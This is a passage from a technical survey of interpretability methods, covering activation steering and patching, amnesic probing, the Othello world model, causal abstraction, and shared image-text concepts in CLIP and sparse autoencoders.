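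Steering adds a direction, with a strength $\alpha$ that the researcher chooses:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Swapping, also called activation patching or an interchange intervention, takes the new value from a real run of the model. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". If a researcher copies one component's activation from the first run into the second and the model answers "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are. A swap from input $A$ into input $B$ can also be limited to one direction:

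$$h_B' = h_B + (v \cdot h_A - v \cdot h_B)\,v$$

Ablation tests whether the model needs a direction, whereas steering and swapping test whether changing the direction is enough to change the output, and the results can differ. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model can sometimes compensate for a missing component. A small loss of accuracy therefore does not prove that the model wasn't using the component. A large loss is ambiguous too, because the direction may also carry other properties. Removing random directions gives a baseline for the general damage that ablation causes.

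A network may encode a property along several directions, and removing one of them can leave the property readable. Suppose the activations for singular and plural sentences differ on average by $(1, 1)$, and the noise has a variance of 1 in the first number and 4 in the second. The best linear probe relies more on the cleaner number, with weights proportional to $(1, 0.25)$. Projecting out that direction leaves an average difference of $(-0.18, 0.71)$, which a new probe can detect. Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, therefore repeats the projection:

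1. Train a linear probe for the property.
2. Project the probe's direction out of all the activations.
3. Train a new probe on the result, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.
4. Run the rest of the model on these activations and measure how its predictions change.

If the predictions worsen much more than they do after removing the same number of random directions, the model probably relied on the property or on something closely tied to it. If they do not worsen, the property may still be present in a non-linear form, because the procedure stops when linear probes can no longer detect it.

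### The board inside an Othello model

A model of the board game Othello is the standard example of using a probe and an intervention together. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board.

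Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next Othello move from lists such as "F5 D6 C3". It received no rules and no picture of a board, yet it predicted legal moves with high accuracy. They then trained 64 probes, one per square, to classify the square as black, white or blank. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), probes with one hidden layer were wrong 1.7% of the time on the trained model and 26.2% of the time on a randomly initialised one. Linear probes did little better than chance.

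Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, explain why a probe's low error does not show that the model computes the Othello board. The activations must contain the list of moves, so a flexible probe could learn the rules of the game during its own training and work out the board from that list.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues addressed this by using gradient descent to edit the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then running the remaining layers. The model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce, which would be hard to explain if the activations encoded only a list of moves.

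In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled, although the failure had seemed to show that the model encoded the board non-linearly. When they labelled each disc "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, linear probes worked, with an error below 10%. They could also change the model's predictions just by adding vectors to its activations.

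A little algebra shows how the choice of labels can make such a difference. Let $m$ be $+1$ if a disc belongs to the player about to move and $-1$ if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be $+1$ on black's turn and $-1$ on white's. The disc's colour, with $+1$ for black, is then the product

$$c = m\,t$$

Suppose the model encodes $m$ and $t$ along separate directions. Suppose also that they are independent of each other and that each is positive as often as negative. Then $\mathbb{E}[c\,m] = \mathbb{E}[t] = 0$ and $\mathbb{E}[c\,t] = \mathbb{E}[m] = 0$, so the colour is uncorrelated with both. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ predicts the colour better than guessing, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute their product.

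Labelling the discs "mine" and "yours" is more useful to the model than labelling them by colour, because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players and one set of weights can serve both. People describe the board by colour because that is what they see.

A probe may therefore fail because the researcher chose the wrong variables, and an intervention can fail for the same reason. Amnesic probing for black against white would have removed nothing, since no linear probe could read the colours, and the model's unchanged predictions would have suggested that it did not use them. Similarly, a video model might encode a ball's motion relative to another object, which a linear probe for the ball's direction across the frame could miss.

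### Activations that no input produces

The edited Othello boards show that a model can respond sensibly to states that never occur in normal use. But this isn't guaranteed, and an intervention can easily create activations for which the model's behaviour is weak evidence of how it normally works.

Suppose a network encodes a ball's direction on a circle, with 0° at $(1, 0)$ and 90° at $(0, 1)$. A researcher who knows only about the first coordinate copies its value from the 90° clip into the 0° clip. The result is $(0, 0)$, the centre of the circle, which represents no direction. Each value came from a real clip, but no clip produces both together. Steering with a large $\alpha$ has the same problem. Adding $(0, 3)$ to $(1, 0)$ gives a point more than three times as far from the centre as any real activation.

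Later layers may not process such a point the way they process activations in normal runs. Grant and colleagues, whose work Sutter, Yao and colleagues discuss, divide departures from the usual range into harmless ones, which have no effect on later layers, and pernicious ones, which activate pathways the model was not using. A researcher can at least compare the edited activations with real ones and keep $\alpha$ within the range that occurs naturally. This helps less when each coordinate looks normal but their combination is impossible.

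### The dormant pathway

Makelov and colleagues showed how a swap along one direction can seem to locate a property where the model doesn't use it. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and later layers respond only to the second. Input $A$ produces $(1, 0)$ and input $B$ produces $(-1, 0)$. The first number is disconnected, because it separates the inputs but cannot affect the output. The second is dormant, because it could affect the output but is zero for both inputs.

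Swapping either number alone does nothing. Now swap along the diagonal, $v = (0.71, 0.71)$. The components of $A$ and $B$ along it are 0.71 and −0.71, so the swap adds 1.41 times $v$ to $B$:

$$(-1, 0) + 1.41 \times (0.71,\ 0.71) = (0, 1)$$

The second number is now 1, and the output changes. The disconnected number supplied the difference between the inputs, and the dormant number produced the effect on the output. The swap connected these two numbers, which the network itself does not connect.

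They then looked for this in GPT-2 Small, using sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat one of the names, as in "John gave a bottle of milk to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Other researchers had already found that certain attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. To find a direction that carries this information, Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). DAS uses gradient descent to find the direction along which swapping activations best produces the intended change in the output.

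They searched the neurons of one feed-forward step and the residual stream. In the feed-forward step, 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions are disconnected. In the results below, a fall of 100% means the model's average preference for the correct name fell to zero.

| What the researchers swapped | Fall in preference for the correct name | Answers changed to the other name |
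|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the feed-forward step | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction among them | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping all the neurons slightly strengthened the correct answer, but swapping only one direction among them removed almost half of the model's preference for it. Most of that effect vanished after removing the part of the direction that is disconnected from the model's output. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, so Makelov and colleagues accept that it really carries the information.

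Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this test can reject good directions too. Their example is a toy network from the original paper, which copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third unit carries the signal, since swapping its value from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the output from 1 to 5. But the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ also has a disconnected part, because raising $h_3$ by 2 and lowering $h_2$ by 1 leaves the output the same. When Wu and colleagues removed that part, the swap raised the output only to 1.8.

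Their calculation leaves the remaining vector, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, at its reduced length. A swap along a direction requires a vector of length one, and rescaling this one to that length gives an output of 5. The illusory direction, $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$, also gives 5, so the test still does not distinguish them in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden units exchanges the roles of the two directions.

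Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The learned direction in the feed-forward step changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to the same signal, so three components with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. More fundamentally, Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". Inputs can vary along directions that later layers ignore, and they see a swap that exploits this as a discovery about the network's geometry.

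Both sides agree that the swap changes the output, but they disagree about whether this makes the direction part of the model's computation. If "uses" refers to what happens in normal runs, the first row of the table is the most informative. Swapping every neuron transfers everything the feed-forward step contributes, and it did not move the answer in the intended direction. Two parts of the step could still carry the signal and cancel each other out, but Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this would happen in every layer where such directions are found.

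### When a part has more effect than the whole

The learned direction in the residual stream had a larger effect than the entire residual stream, 140.7% against 123.6%. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this happens. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between two runs' activations and $w$ the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each activation changes slightly. For small changes, swapping everything has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$, and swapping along a direction $d$ has the effect $(w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$. Over a full set of orthogonal directions $d_i$, the parts add up to the whole:

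$$w \cdot \Delta = \sum_i (w \cdot d_i)(d_i \cdot \Delta)$$

Swapping a part can therefore have a larger effect than swapping the whole only if the other parts move the output in the opposite direction. With $w = (1, 0)$ and $\Delta = (1, 1.73)$, for example, swapping the whole has an effect of 1, while a swap along $(0.87, 0.5)$ has an effect of 1.5 and a swap along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.5. The dormant pathway is the extreme case, where swapping the whole has no effect because the effects of the parts cancel.

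DAS usually trains with a cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding larger effects, so it tends to find directions like $(0.87, 0.5)$. On one movie-review task, its direction in a small Qwen model moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. The excess mostly disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the loss, to reward matching the effect of the real input. So an unusually large effect is weak evidence that a learned direction isolates a property cleanly. Swapping the whole activation at the same place involves no training and gives a fairer reference.

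### Measuring an intervention with another probe

Researchers sometimes check an intervention with a second probe on a later layer. They steer the activations towards "left", and the later probe duly reports that the ball is moving left. This can succeed even if no layer uses the direction, because the residual stream carries the added vector forward. If $F(h)$ is everything the layers in between add, and they ignore $v$, then

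$$h_{\text{later}}' = (h + \alpha v) + F(h) = h_{\text{later}} + \alpha v$$

Adding $\alpha v$ changes the score of a later probe with weights $u$ by $\alpha\, u \cdot v$. If the two layers encode the property along similar directions, the intervention will appear successful on the probe regardless of what the model does with the vector.

The Othello experiments avoided this by checking the model's predicted moves. V-JEPA 2 has no decoder, but its predictor outputs encodings for the hidden patches. Instead of using a second probe, researchers can compare these encodings with those of a real clip in which the ball moves the other way.

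### Causal abstraction

So far, each intervention has tested one property. Geiger, Lu and colleagues extended the idea to a whole algorithm. In their example, a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. If so, replacing the activation at $L$ with the one from another input should have the same effect as replacing $S$ in the algorithm with that input's sum. With a base input of (1, 2, 3) and a source input of (4, 5, 6), the algorithm then gives $4 + 5 + 3 = 12$, so the network should also output 12 when it processes (1, 2, 3) with the activation at $L$ from its run on (4, 5, 6).

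If the network $N$ and the algorithm $C$ agree for every pair of inputs and every variable, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Real networks rarely match perfectly, so researchers report swap accuracy (usually called interchange intervention accuracy), the share of $n$ base-source pairs $(b_j, s_j)$ on which the two agree:

$$\text{swap accuracy} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\!\left[\, N^{L \leftarrow s_j}(b_j) = C^{S \leftarrow s_j}(b_j) \,\right]$$

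*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) notes that trying every pair is usually impractical, so researchers sample them. An average can also hide a clear pattern. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) divides the inputs into groups and finds that a proposed algorithm can be nearly perfect on some groups even when it doesn't fit the others.

Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried the method on a difficult set of logic puzzles in English. A model based on BERT solved 88% of them, and swaps showed that it partly followed the structure of the algorithm that had generated the answers. A simpler network solved 46% and showed no such structure.

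In the strictest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm must have its own separate set of neurons. This requirement matters because agreement under interventions does not by itself establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains. But trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons that also serve other purposes, so DAS first rotates the activations and then looks for the variables among the rotated coordinates. In one task it reached a swap accuracy of 100%.

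### Any algorithm in any network

If rotations are acceptable, it is natural to ask about more flexible mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any restriction on the mapping, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, as long as swapped values come from real inputs. The proof has five premises:

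- The possible inputs are countable, as they are for text or for images with a finite set of pixel values.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, there is some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to line up with the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These are mild assumptions for a large network. The proof works rather like a lookup table. Every input has its own activation, so a mapping can assign to each activation the values that the algorithm's variables have for that input. A swap creates a new combination of values, which the inverse mapping must turn back into an activation. If the mapping is unrestricted, this can be any activation that produces the answer the algorithm requires, and the premise about outputs guarantees that one exists, so the mapping carries out the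 algorithm instead of the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also trained such mappings, using reversible neural networks. On the name-choosing task, they reached near-perfect swap accuracy with randomly initialised Pythia language models. They could also align the algorithm with the two smallest Pythia models, which never learn the task. This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. With the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer mapping gave near-perfect swap accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. With a linear mapping, swap accuracy rose more in line with the model's own performance.

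Not every mapping was easy to learn. One algorithm for comparing pairs of inputs stayed at about 50% even with the flexible mapping. The mapping for the name task failed when the test sentences contained names absent from training, which suggests that it had learned facts about particular names instead of a general way to find the variable.

### Restricting the mapping

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare the theorem to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a loose enough definition, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They accept this conclusion for unrestricted mappings and treat it as a minimal sense of "implements", but argue that such an implementation need not explain anything. A good explanation should also predict what the system does in new cases.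 If a network compares shapes and faces with a general rule for sameness, the same internal variable should work for arrows pointing up and down. One would expect the failure on new names if the mapping fits the network without explaining its behavior.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, which rules out the lookup table but can also rule out real structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small recurrent networks that store a sequence by using a vector's direction for the symbol and its size for the position, which a linear mapping would miss. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) suggests other restrictions: giving each variable its own separate part of the system, penalising mappings that ignore a real causal influence, and changing several variables at once. According to the paper, these reduce the problem but don't remove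 it.

Even a linear mapping can make a model appear to follow a rule that it doesn't follow. Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed this with an invented rule of grammar, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". No competent language model follows this rule, but a model has one direction that separates the two subjects and another that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. If the inputs are well enough separated, a linear mapping can link these directions so that swapping the subject's gender changes the verb. The researchers call this a parasite feature. It resembles the dormant pathway, except that the model may normally use both directions for other purposes.

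A more worrying case involves Llama-3.1-8B, which solves over 99% of two-digit additions. A plausible algorithm computes a variable for whether to carry a one, so replacing its value with the value from a sum without a carry should change the answer to $27 + 64$ from 91 to 81. Rotations alone could not isolate such a variable, but a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two dimensions could. Removing those two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1% on average. The same kind of mapping could also make the carry signal change the answer by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

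## Concepts shared between images and text

An intervention can show that a model uses a direction when it processes sentences. A model that also processes photographs could have one encoding of dogs for both sentences and photographs, or a separate encoding for each.

The claim that a model has a single concept of a dog can mean three things. It can mean a shared response, where the same unit is active for photographs of dogs and for the word "dog". It can mean a shared direction, where the model encodes dogs along the same direction for both kinds of input, whether or not any single unit lines up with it. The most demanding meaning is a shared effect, where a change along that direction alters what the model does with photographs and with sentences in matching ways. A shared response is the easiest to find but the weakest evidence, because a unit can respond to unrelated things in the two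 modalities, such as photographs of dogs and sentences about tax.

### CLIP's multimodal neurons

The best-known shared responses are those of the "multimodal neurons" that Gabriel Goh and colleagues described in CLIP's image encoder in 2021. One was active for photographs of spiders, for Spider-Man and for pictures of the written word "spider". CLIP also classified an apple as an iPod when the researchers stuck a label reading "iPod" on it, which is some evidence that written words and pictured objects have a shared effect on its output.

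CLIP's image encoder receives only pixels, so in these experiments the word had to appear in the picture. The neurons show that the encoder had learned to recognize written words. A photograph and a typed caption cannot activate the same neuron, because CLIP's text encoder has its own neurons and shares only an output space with the image encoder.

Yossi Gandelsman, Alexei Efros and Jacob Steinhardt (2024) used this common output space to describe parts of the image encoder in words. Because of the residual stream, CLIP's encoding of an image is a sum of contributions $c_{l,h,i}$, one for each attention head $h$ in layer $l$ and each patch $i$, plus a remainder $r$. Its similarity to the encoding $t$ of a text therefore splits up in the same way:

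$$x \cdot t = \sum_{l,h,i} c_{l,h,i} \cdot t \; + \; r \cdot t$$

"Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition" searched a large set of text descriptions for the few whose encodings best accounted for each attention head's contributions. Some heads matched mostly colours, others mostly shapes or places. Removing heads that tracked location made CLIP better at classifying birds in front of misleading backgrounds, so the descriptions were accurate enough to guide this change. But the method labels an image direction with the nearest text directions, which may not be very near.

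### The modality gap

CLIP's outputs for images and for text occupy separate regions of the space they are meant to share. Researchers call this the modality gap, and *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) credits its discovery to a 2022 study by Liang and colleagues. Two images, or two texts, are on average closer to each other than an image is to a text.

CLIP's training loss does little to prevent this. Suppose one coordinate records only the modality, with the value $a$ for every image and $-a$ for every text, while the vectors $u$ and $v$, each of length one, carry the content:

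$$x = \big(a,\ \sqrt{1-a^2}\,u\big), \qquad y = \big(-a,\ \sqrt{1-a^2}\,v\big), \qquad x \cdot y = -a^2 + (1-a^2)\,u \cdot v$$

The loss depends only on differences between the similarities in a batch, so the term $-a^2$, which is the same for every image-text pair, cancels. The factor $1-a^2$ shrinks the differences, but CLIP multiplies all similarities by a learned number that can grow to compensate. With $a = 0.6$, a photograph and a perfectly matching caption have a similarity of 0.28, while two unrelated photographs have one of 0.36. CLIP can still pick the right caption because every wrong caption scores lower. This explains why a gap can persist, but not why it appears.

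Yan and colleagues think the gap, which many researchers treat as a flaw, may be useful because some information belongs to one modality, such as texture in images or tone in text. They measured how strongly each number in CLIP's output responds to images relative to text, then set the most image-dominated numbers to zero. Accuracy on an image classification task fell from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after removing as many numbers at random. Removing the text-dominated numbers lowered accuracy on a text task from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% for random removal. These differences are small, and it is doubtful that single output numbers are the right units to study, because rotating the image and text outputs together leaves CLIP's loss unchanged.

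### One concept, two dictionary entries

A sparse autoencoder trained on both image and text encodings could find directions that do not line up with CLIP's output numbers. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained SAEs on four vision-language models, including CLIP, using 600,000 encodings of captioned photographs. They gave each dictionary entry $i$ a modality score, where $f_i$ is the entry's strength:

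$$\text{modality score}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{images}}[f_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{texts}}[f_i]}$$

An entry scores 1 if it is active only for images, 0 if it is active only for text, and 0.5 if it is equally active for both. In all four models, most entries scored close to 0 or 1, and these entries accounted for almost all the total activity. So the SAEs tended to have separate entries for a concept's pictures and its descriptions.

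Chance differences between training runs do not explain this. Dictionaries of 4,096 entries trained from different random seeds had an average match of only 0.16, but the match was 0.92 for the 512 entries that produced about 99% of the activity. The most active entries also stayed much the same when the researchers varied the training mix from five images per text to five texts per image.

The researchers then used each entry's direction as a classifier to separate images from text. The most active entries often did this very well, so their directions partly encode modality. But many entries did little better than guessing, even though nearly all of them were active for only one modality. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to how an SAE selects its active entries. Suppose an entry needs a score of 0.45 for the SAE to keep it, and photographs of dogs give it 0.50 while captions about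 dogs give it 0.40. The entry will be active only for the photographs, although its direction fits the captions nearly as well.

A single-modality entry can therefore have a close counterpart in the other modality. To find such pairs, Papadimitriou and colleagues defined a bridge score for entries $i$ and $j$ with directions $d_i$ and $d_j$:

$$B_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[f_i(\text{image})\, f_j(\text{caption})\big] \times (d_i \cdot d_j)$$

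The score is an average over matching images and captions, so it is high when the two entries are active together and point in similar directions. An entry for pictures of surfboards had high scores with a group of entries for related descriptions. The score does not correct for how often each entry is active, so two very common entries can score highly without a special connection. It also measures only a statistical link, so it does not establish whether altering the surfboard entry for images would have the same effect as altering its counterparts for text.

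### Does the split come from the SAE or the model?

*From Flat to Hierarchical*, which introduced a matching-pursuit SAE, argues that the standard method is at fault. The example with $a = 0.6$ shows how this could happen. If the first coordinate represents modality and the second represents "dog", a photograph of a dog is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and a caption about one is $(-0.6, 0.8)$. An SAE could use one "dog" entry for both, plus an entry for the modality, with strengths that add up to 1.4. Or it could use separate entries for dog pictures and dog captions, with only one active at a time, at strength 1. A sparsity penalty favours the second solution, just as it favours merging "red" and "ball".

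An ordinary SAE scores all its entries at once. A matching-pursuit SAE picks the entry that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. In the example, subtracting the modality entry's contribution of 0.6 or −0.6 leaves $(0, 0.8)$ for both the photograph and the caption. *From Flat to Hierarchical* proposes that something like this happens in CLIP. The matching-pursuit SAE's modality scores were spread much more evenly, with many near the middle.

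*Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) modifies the same method to favour shared entries. It assumes that a concept common to both modalities has the same average squared strength in each, and penalises entries that depart from this. But an entry that is active on unrelated images and text, such as photographs of dogs and captions about tax, could meet this condition perfectly. It would also have a modality score of 0.5.

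According to Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, the split largely reflects the model. They trained one SAE on image encodings and another on text encodings, then looked for pairs of entries that were active for matching images and captions. If a concept had a single direction, the two entries in a pair should point the same way. Lee and colleagues measured the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them:

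| Entries compared | Mean cosine distance | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| Two image SAEs with different random seeds | 0.17 | 34° |
| Two text SAEs with different random seeds | 0.17 | 34° |
| An image SAE and a text SAE | 0.56 | 64° |
| The same, only the 5% most stable entries of each | 0.27 | 43° |

They checked the result with human labels for 65 kinds of object, finding the entry in each SAE that best indicated each object's presence. The mean distance was 0.51, so the differences do not depend on matching entries by their activity.

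The last row of the table weakens the conclusion somewhat. Entries that reappear reliably across training runs have much more similar directions in the two modalities, so part of the 0.56 probably comes from unstable entries. Only about 4% of the pairs are this stable, and their directions still differ.

The angle may also reflect a difference in modality rather than in the concept. In the example, the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(-0.6, 0.8)$ are 74° apart, although their "dog" components are identical and they differ only along the modality axis. Lee and colleagues' SAEs have constant terms that could absorb such an offset, but measuring the angles again after removing the modality axis would be a clearer test. Their proof that a modality gap implies different directions doesn't resolve this, because it guarantees a difference for at least one concept, which could be modality itself.

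If the directions of individual concepts do differ, forcing each concept into one entry has a cost. Let $\rho$ be the cosine between a concept's image direction $\phi$ and its text direction $\psi$. The best single direction lies halfway between them. The squared cosine of its angle with either is $(1+\rho)/2$, so it misses a share of

$$1 - \frac{1+\rho}{2} = \frac{1-\rho}{2}$$

of the squared strength. With the average distance of 0.56, $\rho$ is 0.44 and the loss is 28%. An SAE with enough entries avoids the loss by splitting the concept, even without a sparsity penalty. One with too few entries will merge directions that are close together, whether or not they stand for the same concept.

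Lee and colleagues therefore keep the SAEs separate and pair up their entries afterwards. With CLIP, this method found the right caption for 16.0% of images from the SAE strengths alone, compared with 6.1% for a single shared SAE and 4.7% for a shared SAE with the equal-strength preference. But they added that preference to an ordinary SAE, so the comparison does not show how a matching-pursuit SAE would have done. The pairing matched the independently chosen image and text entries for only 29 of the 65 objects. In a separate comparison, a rotation that could mix entries found the right caption more often than one-to-one pairing did (25.5% against 18.7%), which suggests that many concepts have no exact counterpart.

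To test for a shared effect, they also took the direction of the image counterpart to the text entry for "elephant" and added it to the encodings of photographs without elephants. A search with the altered encodings then ranked photographs of elephants higher, and this method worked better than the others. The search ranks photographs by their similarity to the altered encoding, without any further layers, so the result confirms that the pairing is meaningful but provides little evidence about how a model computes with the concept.

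### A structured SAE and a small gain

In other vision-language models, image patches and words pass through the same layers, so a single neuron or direction can respond to both. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied one such model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*. They noticed that SAE entries are often messy on the image side. For example, an entry for a park bench might also be active on the grass around it.

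Liao and colleagues' structured SAE first groups each image's patches into regions, using the model's attention and the distance between patches. Training then penalises an entry for being active in several regions, and a region for needing many entries. These penalties apply only to images, but the researchers expected cleaner image concepts to make the text concepts align with them.

As a check, a language model summarised what activated each entry in images and in text, then judged whether the two summaries agreed. The consistency rate is the share of multimodal entries whose summaries were judged to agree. The last column below multiplies this rate by the share of entries that were multimodal, which gives the proportion of all describable entries with a consistent meaning in both modalities.

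| Layer | Multimodal entries, ordinary → structured | Consistency rate | Consistent share of all describable entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.2% → 72.1% | 29.4% → 33.7% | 22.7% → 24.3% |
| 10 | 77.0% → 48.2% | 32.7% → 36.6% | 25.2% → 17.6% |
| 15 | 68.1% → 40.4% | 32.2% → 34.8% | 21.9% → 14.1% |
| 20 | 65.6% → 54.9% | 30.8% → 31.9% | 20.2% → 17.5% |

The consistency rate rose at every layer, by about 3 percentage points on average. But the structured SAE had fewer multimodal entries, so the share of entries with one meaning in both modalities fell at three of the four layers. The higher consistency rate may come partly from sorting doubtful entries into the image-only group.

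The low rate in both versions is more striking. About two thirds of the entries that respond to both images and text appear to represent different concepts in each. For example, one entry in the structured SAE responded to pictures of pugs and to the word "umpire". The exact figure depends on the language model's judgement, and comparing it with the rate for randomly paired summaries would help to interpret it.

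### Separately trained models

V-JEPA 2 learned from video alone, so it has no text encoding of a rolling ball to compare with its video encoding. Its encodings can still be compared with those of a separate language model. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks grow and train on more data, their encodings converge on a common representation of the world, whatever the modality.

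Two separately trained models have unrelated axes and often different numbers of dimensions, so one cannot compare their directions one by one. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. For each of 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia, they found the ten most similar images according to a vision model and the ten most similar captions according to a language model, then counted how many pairs appeared in both lists. As Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, write it, with $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ for the $k$ nearest neighbours of pair $i$, the score is

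$$\text{mutual } k\text{NN} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{\text{image}}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Koepke and colleagues obtained a score of 0.135 with DINOv2 and a small language model, which means that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.35 of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues had found that the score rose as language models improved, and took this as evidence that the representations of vision and language models were converging.

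#### Similarity without learning

Before interpreting such a score, one needs to know what unrelated models would get. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the answer can be surprisingly high. A common alternative to counting neighbours is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which mainly reflects the directions with the most variance. For encodings $X$ and $Y$ of the same $n$ inputs, with their averages subtracted, its linear form is

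$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert X^{\top} Y \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top} X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^{\top} Y \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. If $X$ and $Y$ contain independent random numbers, with $d$ numbers per input, CKA comes out at roughly $d/(n+d)$. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 numbers for each, two completely unrelated models would score about 0.5, and wider models would score higher still. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper models.

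Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions many times, repeating the analysis each time, including the search for the best layers, and counting only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The apparent convergence in measures such as CKA largely disappeared. Image and text representations still shared neighbours, but the distances to those neighbours no longer matched.

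Shuffling tests whether the two models respond to the same content, but not whether they learned to do so in training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models and found a CKA of 0.864 between networks with random weights, higher than the 0.612 between trained ones. Networks with similar designs process the same sentences in similar ways even before training. This result covers only language models, though, and a vision model and a language model have less in common to begin with.

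#### More neighbours to choose from

In a collection of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, so a vision model and a language model may agree about neighbours only because both separate cars from churches. Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million images, and the two models' agreement on each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger collection, a car's neighbours in the vision model were cars in the same pose, while its neighbours in the language model were captions about the same make of car. Pairs of models from the same modality still scored between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection had not made agreement impossible. The score across modalities stayed stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection. A video encoder and an audio encoder showed the same pattern when compared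 with a language model, though in smaller collections.

The captions might be the problem, since few mention a car's pose. To test this, Koepke and colleagues generated descriptions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares how models rank the distances between all pairs of images. Agreement between vision and language models rose until descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then levelled off at 51 to 58% of the agreement between vision models.

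They conclude that the two modalities share coarse categories but arrange the details differently. Some of their figures fit this less neatly. Within single categories, where only details can differ, agreement across modalities was 77 to 85% of the agreement between vision models. For the averages of whole categories, the proportion was similar, at about 84% (0.79 across modalities divided by 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models).

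#### Do better language models match better?

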